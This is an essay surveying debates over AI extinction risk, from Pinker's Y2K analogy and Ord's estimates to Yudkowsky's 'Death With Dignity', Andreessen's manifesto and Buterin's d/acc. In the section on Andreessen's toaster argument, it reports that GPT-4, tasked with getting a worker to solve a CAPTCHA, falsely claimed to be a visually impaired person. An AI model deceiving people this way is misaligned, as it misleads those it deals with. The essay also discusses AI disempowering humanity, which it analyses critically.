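Pinker also argues from history, noting that prophets, and later scientists, have predicted the end of the world since at least the time of the Hebrew Bible. His favourite example is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so experts feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the date as 1900 and crash, disrupting banks, power plants and aircraft. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but little went wrong even in countries that had barely prepared. Pinker considers annihilation by AI a twenty-first-century version of the Y2K bug, though he grants that one false alarm does not prove that all alarms are false.

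Others have since extended the list. Louis Anslow's Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper warnings about bicycles, radio and other inventions that now seem harmless. In *New Podcast*, McBride introduces an interview with Anslow that covers why "fear-mongers never pay for being wrong". But the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine, did pay for a wrong prediction. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next decade. They fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The people who laughed at bicycle scares were right, but most of the scares concerned morals, health or manners. They show that people often dislike new things, but give little guidance about a machine that might kill everyone.

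An April 2026 essay in Palladium traces the popular fear that technology would end civilisation back only to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West concluded that another industrial war might destroy it. The early Industrial Revolution had produced no such popular fear. In the 1860s, British intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice.

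This history discredits the prophets less than the essay's opening suggests. The writers of the 1920s and 1930s had watched machine guns kill men by the hundred and reasoned that later weapons would be worse. Some predicted the bombing of cities, and Palladium credits them with this, though it says they overestimated how much bombing would decide wars. Civilisation survived the Second World War, contrary to the prophecy, but the war killed tens of millions of people. A government that ignored the warnings in 1930 because earlier prophets had been wrong would have made a terrible mistake.

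Many of those writers also left the outcome open. The mining engineer T. A. Rickard asked in 1932 whether people would mend their ways or rush down the slope to perdition. On the whole, the first people to expect a technological apocalypse did not give up. Statesmen who shared the fear founded the League of Nations and negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships.

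Counting all such warnings as failures hides important differences between them:

| Warning | What happened | Did people act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial war will destroy civilisation | A second world war killed tens of millions, and civilisation survived | Yes, but the treaties did not prevent the war |
| Population growth will cause mass starvation | Harvests grew faster than population, and birth rates fell | Partly, through crop research and family planning |
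| The world will run out of key resources | Higher prices encouraged thrift, new supplies and substitutes | Mostly without a plan |
| The Y2K bug will paralyse computers | A few minor failures | Yes, though places that did little also escaped |
| Industrial chemicals will destroy the ozone layer | The layer thinned and is now slowly recovering | Yes, through a treaty that phased the chemicals out |
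| Nuclear war will end civilisation | It has not happened so far | Partly, through test bans and smaller arsenals |

The ozone layer is the clearest case of a warning that looks exaggerated only because it worked. In 2009 NASA scientists and colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that two thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Pinker himself counts the ozone hole and atmospheric nuclear testing among the problems the world has dealt with. But to credit a warning with averting a disaster, risk advocates have to show what would have happened without it, as the ozone scientists did. The evidence on Y2K is mixed, because places that made few repairs themselves could still benefit from those that software companies had made elsewhere. The evidence on resource shortages favours Pinker, since rising prices brought about most of the changes that people who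 predicted shortages had wanted governments to make.

### Why nobody records a correct prophecy of extinction

If a thousand civilisations each faced a danger with even odds of killing everyone, about five hundred would survive. A historian in any of those could truthfully write that all prophecies of extinction had failed, and sceptics there would find this reassuring, but the other five hundred would have no historians. Only survivors can collect the evidence, a filter that philosophers call an observation selection effect.

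Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under that hypothesis. A surviving historian is certain to find no past extinction, whether the danger was 1% or 50%, so the finding doesn't favor either figure. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom made a related point about natural disasters in 2010. The geological record that people study can't include catastrophes large enough to have prevented people from existing, so such catastrophes look rarer than they are.

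Some philosophers resist this conclusion, drawing on John Leslie's example of a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, all of whom fire and miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still strong evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. In the same way, if the twentieth century had been extremely dangerous, people would probably not be here to discuss it, so their survival may be some evidence that it was safer than it looked. Philosophers still disagree about which way of reasoning is right.

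The selection effect also applies to very few of the failed prophecies. If Ehrlich's famines had come, or if planes had fallen from the sky on 1 January 2000, many people would have survived to report it, so the failure of these prophecies is fair evidence that experts overestimate how helpless people will be. A nuclear war or a collapse of civilisation would probably leave survivors too. The reply works only for prophecies of extinction, or of something so close to it that nobody would be keeping records.

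### What a base rate can show

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a run of failures into a probability. If n prophecies have all failed, and nothing else distinguishes the next one, the chance that it will come true is:

1 / (n + 2)

After 20 failures this gives about 4.5%, and after 98 it gives 1%. Such low odds are good reason to doubt the next prophet, but even a 1% chance of extinction would be serious.

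The rule also depends on the cases being alike, and people can choose cases that suit them. A sceptic compares AI with overpopulation and Y2K. Risk advocates prefer to compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, which went badly for many large animals and for the other human species that *Homo sapiens* met. Neither comparison is obviously right, because nobody has built a superintelligence before. A base rate is a starting point to adjust for specific evidence. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and then finds evidence ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not should move to about 9%. Palladium seems to accept this when it says each prediction needs its own evaluation, and so does Pinker when he argues about AI directly.

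Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest answer from the other side in *The Precipice* (2020). He agrees with Pinker that life has improved enormously and that people need technology to escape natural dangers such as asteroids. He also thinks that humanity's long record tells against one kind of risk. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been:

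0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 500 million

The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1% per century. But nuclear weapons had existed for only 75 years when Ord wrote. Even if they carried a 50% risk of extinction per century, people would have had a 59% chance of surviving those years, so their survival is weak evidence about the dangers that people create, and advanced AI has no track record. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI accounting for the largest share, at one in ten. These are his personal judgements, and Pinker's complaint that such numbers only reflect the assessor's confidence applies to them.

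The selection effect also applies to Ord's calculation, since humans could not have observed their own extinction in the Stone Age. He therefore also considers how long other human species lasted and how often mass extinctions occur, which people can study even when a species died out. Without that extra evidence, a risk advocate who dismissed humanity's survival when Pinker cited it could not consistently rely on it.

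Ord argues that a society that demands a precedent before it acts will never act to prevent extinction, because no one would be left after the first case. He also tells people not to exaggerate existential risk or despair over it, since despair saps their energy and helps to bring about what they fear. He and Pinker agree almost completely about the harm done by resignation.

### "Death With Dignity"

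On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post that seemed to reject Ord's advice. In the title, he announced that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to, and that its chance of survival rounded to 0%. MIRI had been pessimistic for some time. Its head, Nate Soares, had written in December 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to a later MIRI strategy update.

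He worried about motivation. If the chance of survival is tiny, even a brilliant project that doubles it leaves it tiny, and people may see no point in working. So he proposed a different goal, to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, and defined dignity mathematically. If p is the probability of survival, then:

dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

The fraction in brackets is the odds of survival, and doubling the odds adds one point. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one point, as does one that raises it from 20% to 33%, though the second saves far more lives on average. Ten doublings from 0.1% would take the chance of survival to about 50%. Yudkowsky accepted that enough dignity would mean that nobody died, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

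In the rest of the post, he answered imagined questions. Asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, he wrote: "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" He told readers to keep looking for ways to improve the odds and to be ready to use any unexpected luck. He warned them not to talk themselves into a clever scheme by assuming it must work because everyone is dead otherwise. He also told them not to lie to keep others calm, scream in the streets, or break their ethical rules for a plan that would fail anyway. He admitted he had burned himself out and was now trying a little less hard.

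The last question is whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells readers to work out for themselves what is true. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that final answer were jokes. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. He also said that he had surveyed its researchers a year earlier, and that the five who replied put the chance of catastrophe between 66% and 98%.

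The post is not strictly fatalistic, because its scoring system assumes that effort changes the odds. But if the best available project raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, people can remove only a thousandth of the risk, and someone who believes that is close to a fatalist for most practical purposes. Many readers took the post as fatalistic. One newcomer to the site asked whether AI would destroy the planet and there was "no hope for survival". Another reader did not object to the strategy, but said that on an emotional level the slogan was "tantamount to giving up" and that he would not fight as hard for dignity as for a future he wanted.

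Jeffrey Ladish, who also worked on AI risk, agreed with the strategy but disliked its name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) noted that a search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for the few cards that could still win the game, called outs, and plays as if one of them will come. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. Others objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so someone who thinks he has found the only one may take reckless risks for it.

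At least one reader had the opposite reaction to the one Pinker feared, writing that the post and a technical report had made him realise that nobody knew what to do and had finally convinced him to work on alignment himself. These are only anecdotes from people who already followed the subject closely, but they suggest that the same gloomy message can discourage some readers and motivate others.

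Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, disputed the probabilities. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a longer list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano (2022) replied point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of it, including that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that there might be no clear warning beforehand, and that governments could easily respond badly. He also agreed that someone who thinks the situation is doomed should try to improve the log odds.

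Christiano called several of Yudkowsky's conclusions "wildly overconfident". He agreed that people must succeed the first time they face an AI that could overpower them, but he thought they could learn beforehand by studying weaker systems, including ones that pretend to be aligned. He also thought AI would probably speed up alignment research before it became capable of taking over. In his view, Yudkowsky put too much weight on his own failures. Christiano argued that society had spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that ordinary research fields solve routinely.

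Christiano also wrote that Yudkowsky readily assumed a future AI would find some way around any safeguard, but did not give future researchers the same credit for finding ways to make a safeguard work. This criticism resembles David Deutsch's case against pessimism, though Christiano drew a much more cautious conclusion than Deutsch would. He thought nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, and that people might fail even if it turned out to be easy.

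Yudkowsky's institute kept trying to prevent catastrophe. MIRI (2024) reported that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its main work.

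## Cowen, Andreessen and effective accelerationism, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring newspapers and politicians were arguing about AI doom. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, much bolder than its first, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter was published.

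Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, with governments ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, was calmer. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

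The signatories were asking for measures they expected to help, so they were not strictly fatalists. Their critics that year said more about the drawbacks of those measures and the character of the people proposing them than about fatalism.

### Radical uncertainty

*There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) first appeared on 27 March on Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economist Tyler Cowen, under a title that called AI part of an "inevitable turn" in human history. Cowen did not claim that AI was safe. He argued that nobody could know, and that people should go ahead anyway. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

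1. Nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would do.
2. AI is a radical new technology, so every specific story about its future, including extinction, is unlikely.
3. The long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
4. AI offers immense benefits. A country that holds back will probably suffer the upheaval without getting them, and may leave the lead to China.
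5. Therefore people should "take the plunge".

Cowen's main example is the printing press. It helped bring about modern science, but also the wars of religion and the works of Lenin and Hitler, and he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He supports alignment research and has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, but it bothers him that people argue themselves into a belief in doom. He argues that because destroying things is easier than creating them, a story that ends with "boom" is easy to tell, while nobody can describe in advance how a complicated society will hold together. He concludes that the longer people speculate, the more pessimistic they become.

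Three days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023). He reduced Cowen's argument to two lines:

1. The situation is completely uncertain, and nobody has any idea how it will go.
2. Therefore, it will be fine.

Alexander then looked for a missing premise that would make the conclusion follow. One candidate was that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. In response, he imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. No such ship has ever killed anyone, but nobody would find that reassuring. A pessimist can also point to the more intelligent human species that replaced earlier ones. Alexander put that base rate at about 100%, which oversimplifies, since some of the earlier species may have evolved into the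 later ones. His main point was that Cowen had given no reason to prefer one comparison to another.

Another possible premise is that there are many scenarios and extinction is only one of them. Someone who lists a hundred things the aliens might want, with killing everyone as one item, gets a risk of 1%. Adding another hundred harmless motives halves that figure, although the ship is no less dangerous. The last premise Alexander tried was that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. His example was early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence against it either.

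Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he challenged Cowen to name a figure. Calling the risk a "distant possibility" could mean 10% or 1%, and people would want different precautions in each case. But Alexander also wrote that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which repeats the mistake he had just exposed. Ignorance justifies neither Cowen's reassurance nor any particular number. Dividing the future into "extinct" and "not extinct" gives 50%, and adding a third possibility, that people survive but lose control, lowers the figure for extinction to a third.

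The two-line summary is also a little unfair to Cowen, because it leaves out his claims that the old stability is ending anyway and that holding back has downsides of its own. Cowen had anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. His answer amounts to saying that we will soon be unable to stay where we are. Passengers in that position might still want someone to inspect the plane, and the pause letter asked for something much closer to an inspection than to a permanent halt.

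Cowen's case for going ahead with AI immediately also depends on forecasts. He expected the good to considerably outweigh the bad, thought AI might prolong American dominance, and ruled out the possibility of international cooperation. Those guesses may be sensible, but anyone who relies on them has to let risk advocates rely on forecasts too.

In May, Cowen made an argument that did not depend on ignorance. According to the episode summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he said that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain. This argument is about the remedy, and people can test it by examining particular laws. Two years later, *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) made a forecast that was fairly confident given Cowen's radical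 agnosticism, predicting an age of flourishing unlike any before it and a crisis over what it means to be a person.

### The toaster argument

Marc Andreessen had less patience with uncertainty. He helped write the first popular web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023. He argued that intelligence raised people out of mud huts and that AI will give everyone far more of it, so building and spreading AI is a moral obligation. He blamed the alarm about AI on a moral panic like those over electric light and the car, though he granted that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

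Andreessen's main argument against extinction risk was that AI lacks the drive to survive and compete that evolution gave animals. He described AI as code that people write, own and control, and thought it no more likely to come to life than a toaster. He wrote that it is a category error to suppose AI will decide to kill anyone, because it is not alive and "doesn't want".

Risk advocates don't think AI needs to come to life to be dangerous. A chess program doesn't want to win the way a person does, but it still finds the moves that beat its opponent. The alignment problem arises if a system selects actions because they lead to some result, whether or not it feels anything. OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, published that March, contained a small example. Testers had asked the model to get a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was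 a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. The lie served the task, although the testers had set the goal and nothing suggests that GPT-4 had plans of its own.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied on 13 June, focusing on the word "controlled". He called it obviously false that people will completely control any system they build, and said a hacker like Andreessen should know that. He pointed out that the engineers at Chernobyl did not want a meltdown, and that Robert Morris, the student whose program crippled much of the early internet in 1988, did not mean to cripple it. A machine's owner has the right to switch it off, but may not notice the problem in time or understand what the machine is doing.

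Andreessen also called the fear of AI unscientific, and asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are good questions. Researchers can't test extinction itself, but they can test the steps that lead to it, such as whether models deceive their supervisors, or whether training that makes a weak model behave well still works on a stronger one. Consistently good results would be evidence against the warnings. Andreessen's claim that AI will never have goals of its own should also be testable, but he named no result that would make him give it up.

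Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen treated AI as far more important than the toaster he had compared it to, and expected it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He thought the greatest risk was that China might win the race to dominate AI, because its government would use the technology to control people at home and abroad. A machine that could determine which country leads the world is worth worrying about even if it has no wishes. Andreessen accepted one risk on his list, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and his remedies were existing criminal law and better defences, including defensive AI. Both remedies assume that people keep control of the AI they use for defence, which his opponents doubted.

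Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* complained that Andreessen had psychoanalysed people who voiced concerns instead of addressing what they said. Point Nine is also a venture capital firm, so not all technology investors agreed with him.

### A manifesto with a list of enemies

On 16 October, Andreessen (2023) turned from AI to technology as a whole in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which consists mostly of short declarations beginning "We believe". He argues that societies either grow or die, and that only technology can sustain growth because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture about 2% of the value of what they create and everyone else gets the rest. If that is right, the public bears most of the loss when governments hold an invention back.

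Andreessen also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths. He lists car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire among the problems AI could fix, and calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save, he would have made a powerful argument that slowing technology is riskier than the technology itself.

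The argument has a sound core, which goes back to the patients who die waiting for a drug. But it also assumes that the slowdown would hold back the AI that saves lives. A limit on training the largest general-purpose models might have little effect on software that reads X-rays or stops cars from crashing, though it would matter much more if cures depended on those models, as Andreessen seems to expect. The argument further assumes that going faster does not cause more deaths than it prevents, which was the point in dispute. If AI might kill everyone, the claim that speeding up causes deaths is as plausible as the claim that slowing down does, and only an estimate of both risks can settle the matter. Researchers have tried to calculate that trade-off.

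The word "murder" adds nothing to the estimate. If the word applies here, an investor who backs a games company rather than a cancer laboratory would also count as a murderer.

Andreessen then lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". The first name he lists is "existential risk", a term Bostrom had brought into use only about twenty years earlier. Many people who use it want more nuclear power and faster medical research, so Andreessen was placing them in a campaign they also oppose. He also says the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, particularly measures against air pollution.

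Andreessen's claims that he is no utopian and that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy are hard to accept. He wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and he attacks central planning, bureaucracy and universal basic income by name. Meyer (2023) rejects both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

In June 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, offered an explanation for why two thinkers as capable as Cowen and Andreessen had argued so loosely in their recent essays. He supposed they believe the public can adjust only one dial, marked "progress". On this view, talk of extinction from AI makes voters and officials turn the dial down for everything, including housing, energy and medicine, and the resulting rules fail to prevent extinction anyway. A person who believes this will cheer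 for progress as loudly as possible without worrying much about whether each argument is sound.

Mowshowitz thought there was some truth in the idea. He said he would turn up such a dial if he had one, despite the danger from AI, because a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions. He proposed that people worried about AI risk campaign harder for growth in other fields and that techno-optimists, in return, stop using bad arguments to dismiss the risk of extinction. One objection to the dial theory is that societies have slowed particular technologies without stopping the rest. Nuclear power stalled in America during the same decades that computers improved rapidly.

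His theory is also about other people's reasons, and neither Cowen nor Andreessen had said that this was what he was doing. It has the merit of crediting both men with a respectable aim, which Andreessen did not do for the people he called doomers.

### The will of the universe

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that includes Postrel, Deutsch and Julian Simon. The first two entries are anonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, which were leading voices of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. The name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of the money for AI safety research. In December 2023 Forbes identified the man behind Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google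 before founding Extropic, which designs AI hardware.

Verdon and his co-author had set out the movement's principles in 2022, and they began with physics. Consider a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T. If it follows some path and releases heat Q on the way, a standard result in statistical physics compares the probability of that path with the probability of the same path run backwards:

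P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q / kT)

k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. When Q is ten times kT, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so processes that release a lot of heat rarely reverse. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England used such results to suggest why matter with a steady supply of energy might organise itself into structures that, like living things, are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy.

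Verdon and his co-author took the idea much further. In their account, life, markets and AI are successive ways of finding and using energy, and intelligence is useful because it finds more. They concluded that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should help that process along and stop fighting the "thermodynamic will of the universe". They professed no special loyalty to biological life, so in their view a machine civilisation could carry on the process as well as a human one.

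The physics does not support so strong a claim. The formula compares how likely a path is with how likely its reverse is. To say which of two different futures is more likely, a physicist would also need to know how easily the system can reach each one, and nobody can calculate that for a civilisation. For example, a forest dissipates energy much faster when it burns, but most forests are not burning. At best, the formula makes the growth of intelligence unsurprising, but it cannot show that the growth will continue.

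Even if the universe had such a tendency, that would be no reason to favour it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that how things ought to be does not follow from how they are without a further premise about what is good. The biologist Thomas Huxley applied the point to evolution in 1893, when some writers wanted society to imitate the struggle for existence. He replied that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process. People resist physical tendencies when they refrigerate food or set a broken leg, and they do not think it wrong to do so.

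An accelerationist can instead argue from prudence that groups that embrace powerful technology will outcompete groups that refuse it, so anyone who wants their values to survive should join in. This argument is better because it starts from something people care about, but it works only if their values survive the process too. Nick Land, the philosopher from whom Andreessen borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine", wrote in the 1990s that nothing human would make it out of the near future, and he seemed to welcome the prospect. Andreessen insists that the machine works for people and may be the most pro-human thing there is, but he gives no argument that it will keep working for them once it no longer depends on them.

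Many people who put "e/acc" after their names online wanted open-source AI and feared that safety rules would leave a few companies or governments in charge of the technology. They had probably never thought about thermodynamics, and their fear doesn't depend on it. Many people who warn about AI risk share that fear.

### What a motive can show

Andreessen's fullest account of his opponents' motives uses an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 Yandle noticed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays were favoured both by Baptists, who thought drinking on a Sunday was wrong, and by bootleggers, who wanted to be the only people selling. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI believe their own warnings, while the bootleggers are company heads who would profit if regulation shut out competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act,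 the 2010 American banking law. Reformers wanted it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much bigger.

Some evidence supported the suspicion. On 16 May 2023 Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models, and OpenAI could get a licence more easily than a start-up could. The proposed pause would have stopped OpenAI while its rivals caught up, and one signatory of the pause letter was founding a rival at the time. But the bootlegger theory explains some facts badly. Time reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's proposed AI law, and Hinton left a well-paid job at Google before he began to warn the public.

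Yandle's theory concerns who benefits from a law. Andreessen accepts that the Baptists may be right, and bootleggers can profit even from a rule against something dangerous. The theory is a good reason to check whether a proposed licence would protect established companies, but it doesn't justify lowering one's estimate of the danger.

A motive can affect how much weight someone's word deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI threatens extinction, and then hears an expert say that it does. If experts are three times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to about 14%. But if the expert's salary depends on saying it, so that she would say it whether or not it were true, her statement is not evidence for or against the threat, and the estimate should stay at 5%. If she also gives an argument, the reader can check it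 without trusting her.

Andreessen writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". The same test applies to people who gain from AI enthusiasm, including Andreessen and Verdon. Andreessen ends by saying that his firm is thrilled to back as many AI engineers as it can, and in March 2023 it had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. Verdon's company would sell more hardware if AI were built faster. Both men's assurances therefore deserve as much discounting as the warnings of a paid safety researcher, and the arguments on each side have to be judged on their merits.

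Andreessen also suggests that some people who build AI confess their fears about it to show how important their work is, and he says that worry about AI risk has become a cult. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. He adds "AI bans" after the mention of a purified world that follows the disaster. Risk advocates do have a close-knit community with its own jargon and prophets, and people in such groups can reinforce one another's mistakes, so an outsider has reason to count ten members who agree as fewer than ten independent witnesses. That reason is much weaker for Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in mainstream computer science and began to worry late.

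The manifesto would also fit this definition fairly well. Andreessen brings "good news" of a coming transformation, names patron saints and enemies, and offers to lead people "captured" by false ideas out of their pain. This suggests that the definition can't distinguish a cult from any group that expects technology to change the world, though it doesn't show that Andreessen is wrong about AI.

### Which side is the fatalist?

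Several of the people who accused others of fatalism also said that nobody could stop AI, which is closer to fatalism, in the strict sense of the word, than anything in the pause letter. Verdon and his co-author told readers that they could not stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it. Andreessen wrote that it was already too late to contain AI, that it would be everywhere like air, and that preventing this would take a world government controlling every computer. Cowen wrote "we already have taken the plunge".

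To their credit, none of them held consistently to the belief that AI can't be slowed. In June Andreessen predicted that AI's benefits would come quickly "if we let it", and four months later he ended the manifesto with a remark he attributes to David Deutsch, that the future is open and not predetermined. If AI couldn't be slowed, he would have had no grounds for calling it murder to slow AI, and no reason to write a manifesto against people who want to slow it. He also complains that America failed to build the 1,000 nuclear power plants that President Nixon called for in 1973. He blames bad ideas for that, so he must think bad ideas can stop even a very useful technology.

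An accelerationist may mean something more modest, that no single company or country can stop AI by stopping its own work, because others will carry on. This isn't fatalism, and many risk advocates agree with it. Whether it leaves people helpless depends on what the competitors want. Take two laboratories that each choose whether to pause or build. Suppose each values the outcomes as follows: 3 if both pause, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if it pauses alone. If a laboratory thinks its rival will pause with probability r, it expects 3r from pausing and 2r + (1 − r) from building. Pausing is better when:

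3r > r + 1, or r > ½

In this case both laboratories would like to pause, and each will do so if it thinks the other probably will. If everyone tells them that a race is inevitable, and they believe it, r falls below a half and the race begins. But a laboratory that would rather build alone than pause jointly will build regardless of what it expects its rival to do, and only outside enforcement can change the result. Nobody knows which description fits the real companies, and the answer may differ between them.

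The 2025 study *Making AI Inevitable* finds that disagreements over predictions of AI's effects on society rest largely on beliefs about how technology has changed in the past and will change in the future. It also argues that belief in an inevitable transformation puts people under pressure to get there first. Risk advocates can add to that pressure, because telling a government that whoever builds superintelligence will control the future gives it a reason to build AI as well as to fear it.

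The remaining disagreement is practical. Andreessen compared AI to air because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and open-source code. That is true of small models, but in 2023 training a model at the level of GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips. Few companies could make these chips, and they used enough electricity to be hard to hide. A government that wanted to limit such training could have counted and inspected them, at least until cheaper methods caught up. By the end of November, two people who shared most of Andreessen's hopes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had each published a version of techno-optimism in which people decide which technologies to speed up.

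## Optimists who make an exception for AI, 2023 to 2026

Ngo and Buterin agreed with most of what Andreessen said about technology, but denied that it settled what to do about AI. A century of inventions that made life longer and richer is good evidence that people should want more inventions, but much weaker evidence about whether to build the most dangerous one before or after the ones that would make it safe.

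Bostrom had made this point in 2002, calling it "differential technological development". He proposed that societies try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect people from the harmful ones. Ord recommended the idea in *The Precipice* because speeding up a protective technology may be easier than stopping a dangerous one.

An invented example shows why the order matters as well as the speed. Suppose terrorists will be able to engineer a deadly virus four years from now, and that in ten years better vaccines and cleaner indoor air will make such a virus harmless. People are then exposed for six years. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year, the total risk is:

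1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

Bringing the defences forward by three years cuts the risk to about 6%. Doubling the speed of all technology has the same effect, because the virus then arrives in two years and the defences in five. Halving the speed of everything raises the risk to more than 21%. This partly supports the accelerationists, since a slowdown that delays everything equally leaves people exposed for longer. But a general speed-up doesn't change the order in which the virus and the defences arrive, and people avoid the risk entirely only if the defences come first.

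The calculation assumes that the danger builds up year by year. If a superintelligence escapes control on the day someone switches it on, the length of the gap hardly matters, and people are safe only if they already know how to control it.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on 27 November, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to it. Buterin began by agreeing with Andreessen. He showed a chart in which life expectancy dips during both world wars but keeps rising, and concluded that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. He said he felt very uneasy about arguments for slowing anything down.

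He disagreed with Andreessen about why things had gone so well. Air pollution fell and solar panels became cheap, he argued, because scientists, companies and governments spent decades trying to make that happen. He did not believe a "techno-capital machine" would have done it on its own, and he wanted people to choose the direction of technology as well as its speed.

Buterin thought AI was a different kind of technology from the telephone or the printing press, because it is a new sort of mind that may overtake the human mind. He called the risk of extinction a speculative hypothesis, but added that the arguments for it had held up under more than a decade of scrutiny.

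His other fear was tyranny. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that even a despot cannot watch everyone. Buterin noted that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he worried that a board of five might one day control a country with the same methods. If robots replaced soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an order. He also asked people on three social media platforms whether they would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay if a technology was too dangerous for general use. Most chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a random sample, but the result suggests that even people who like technology may accept delay to avoid concentrated power.

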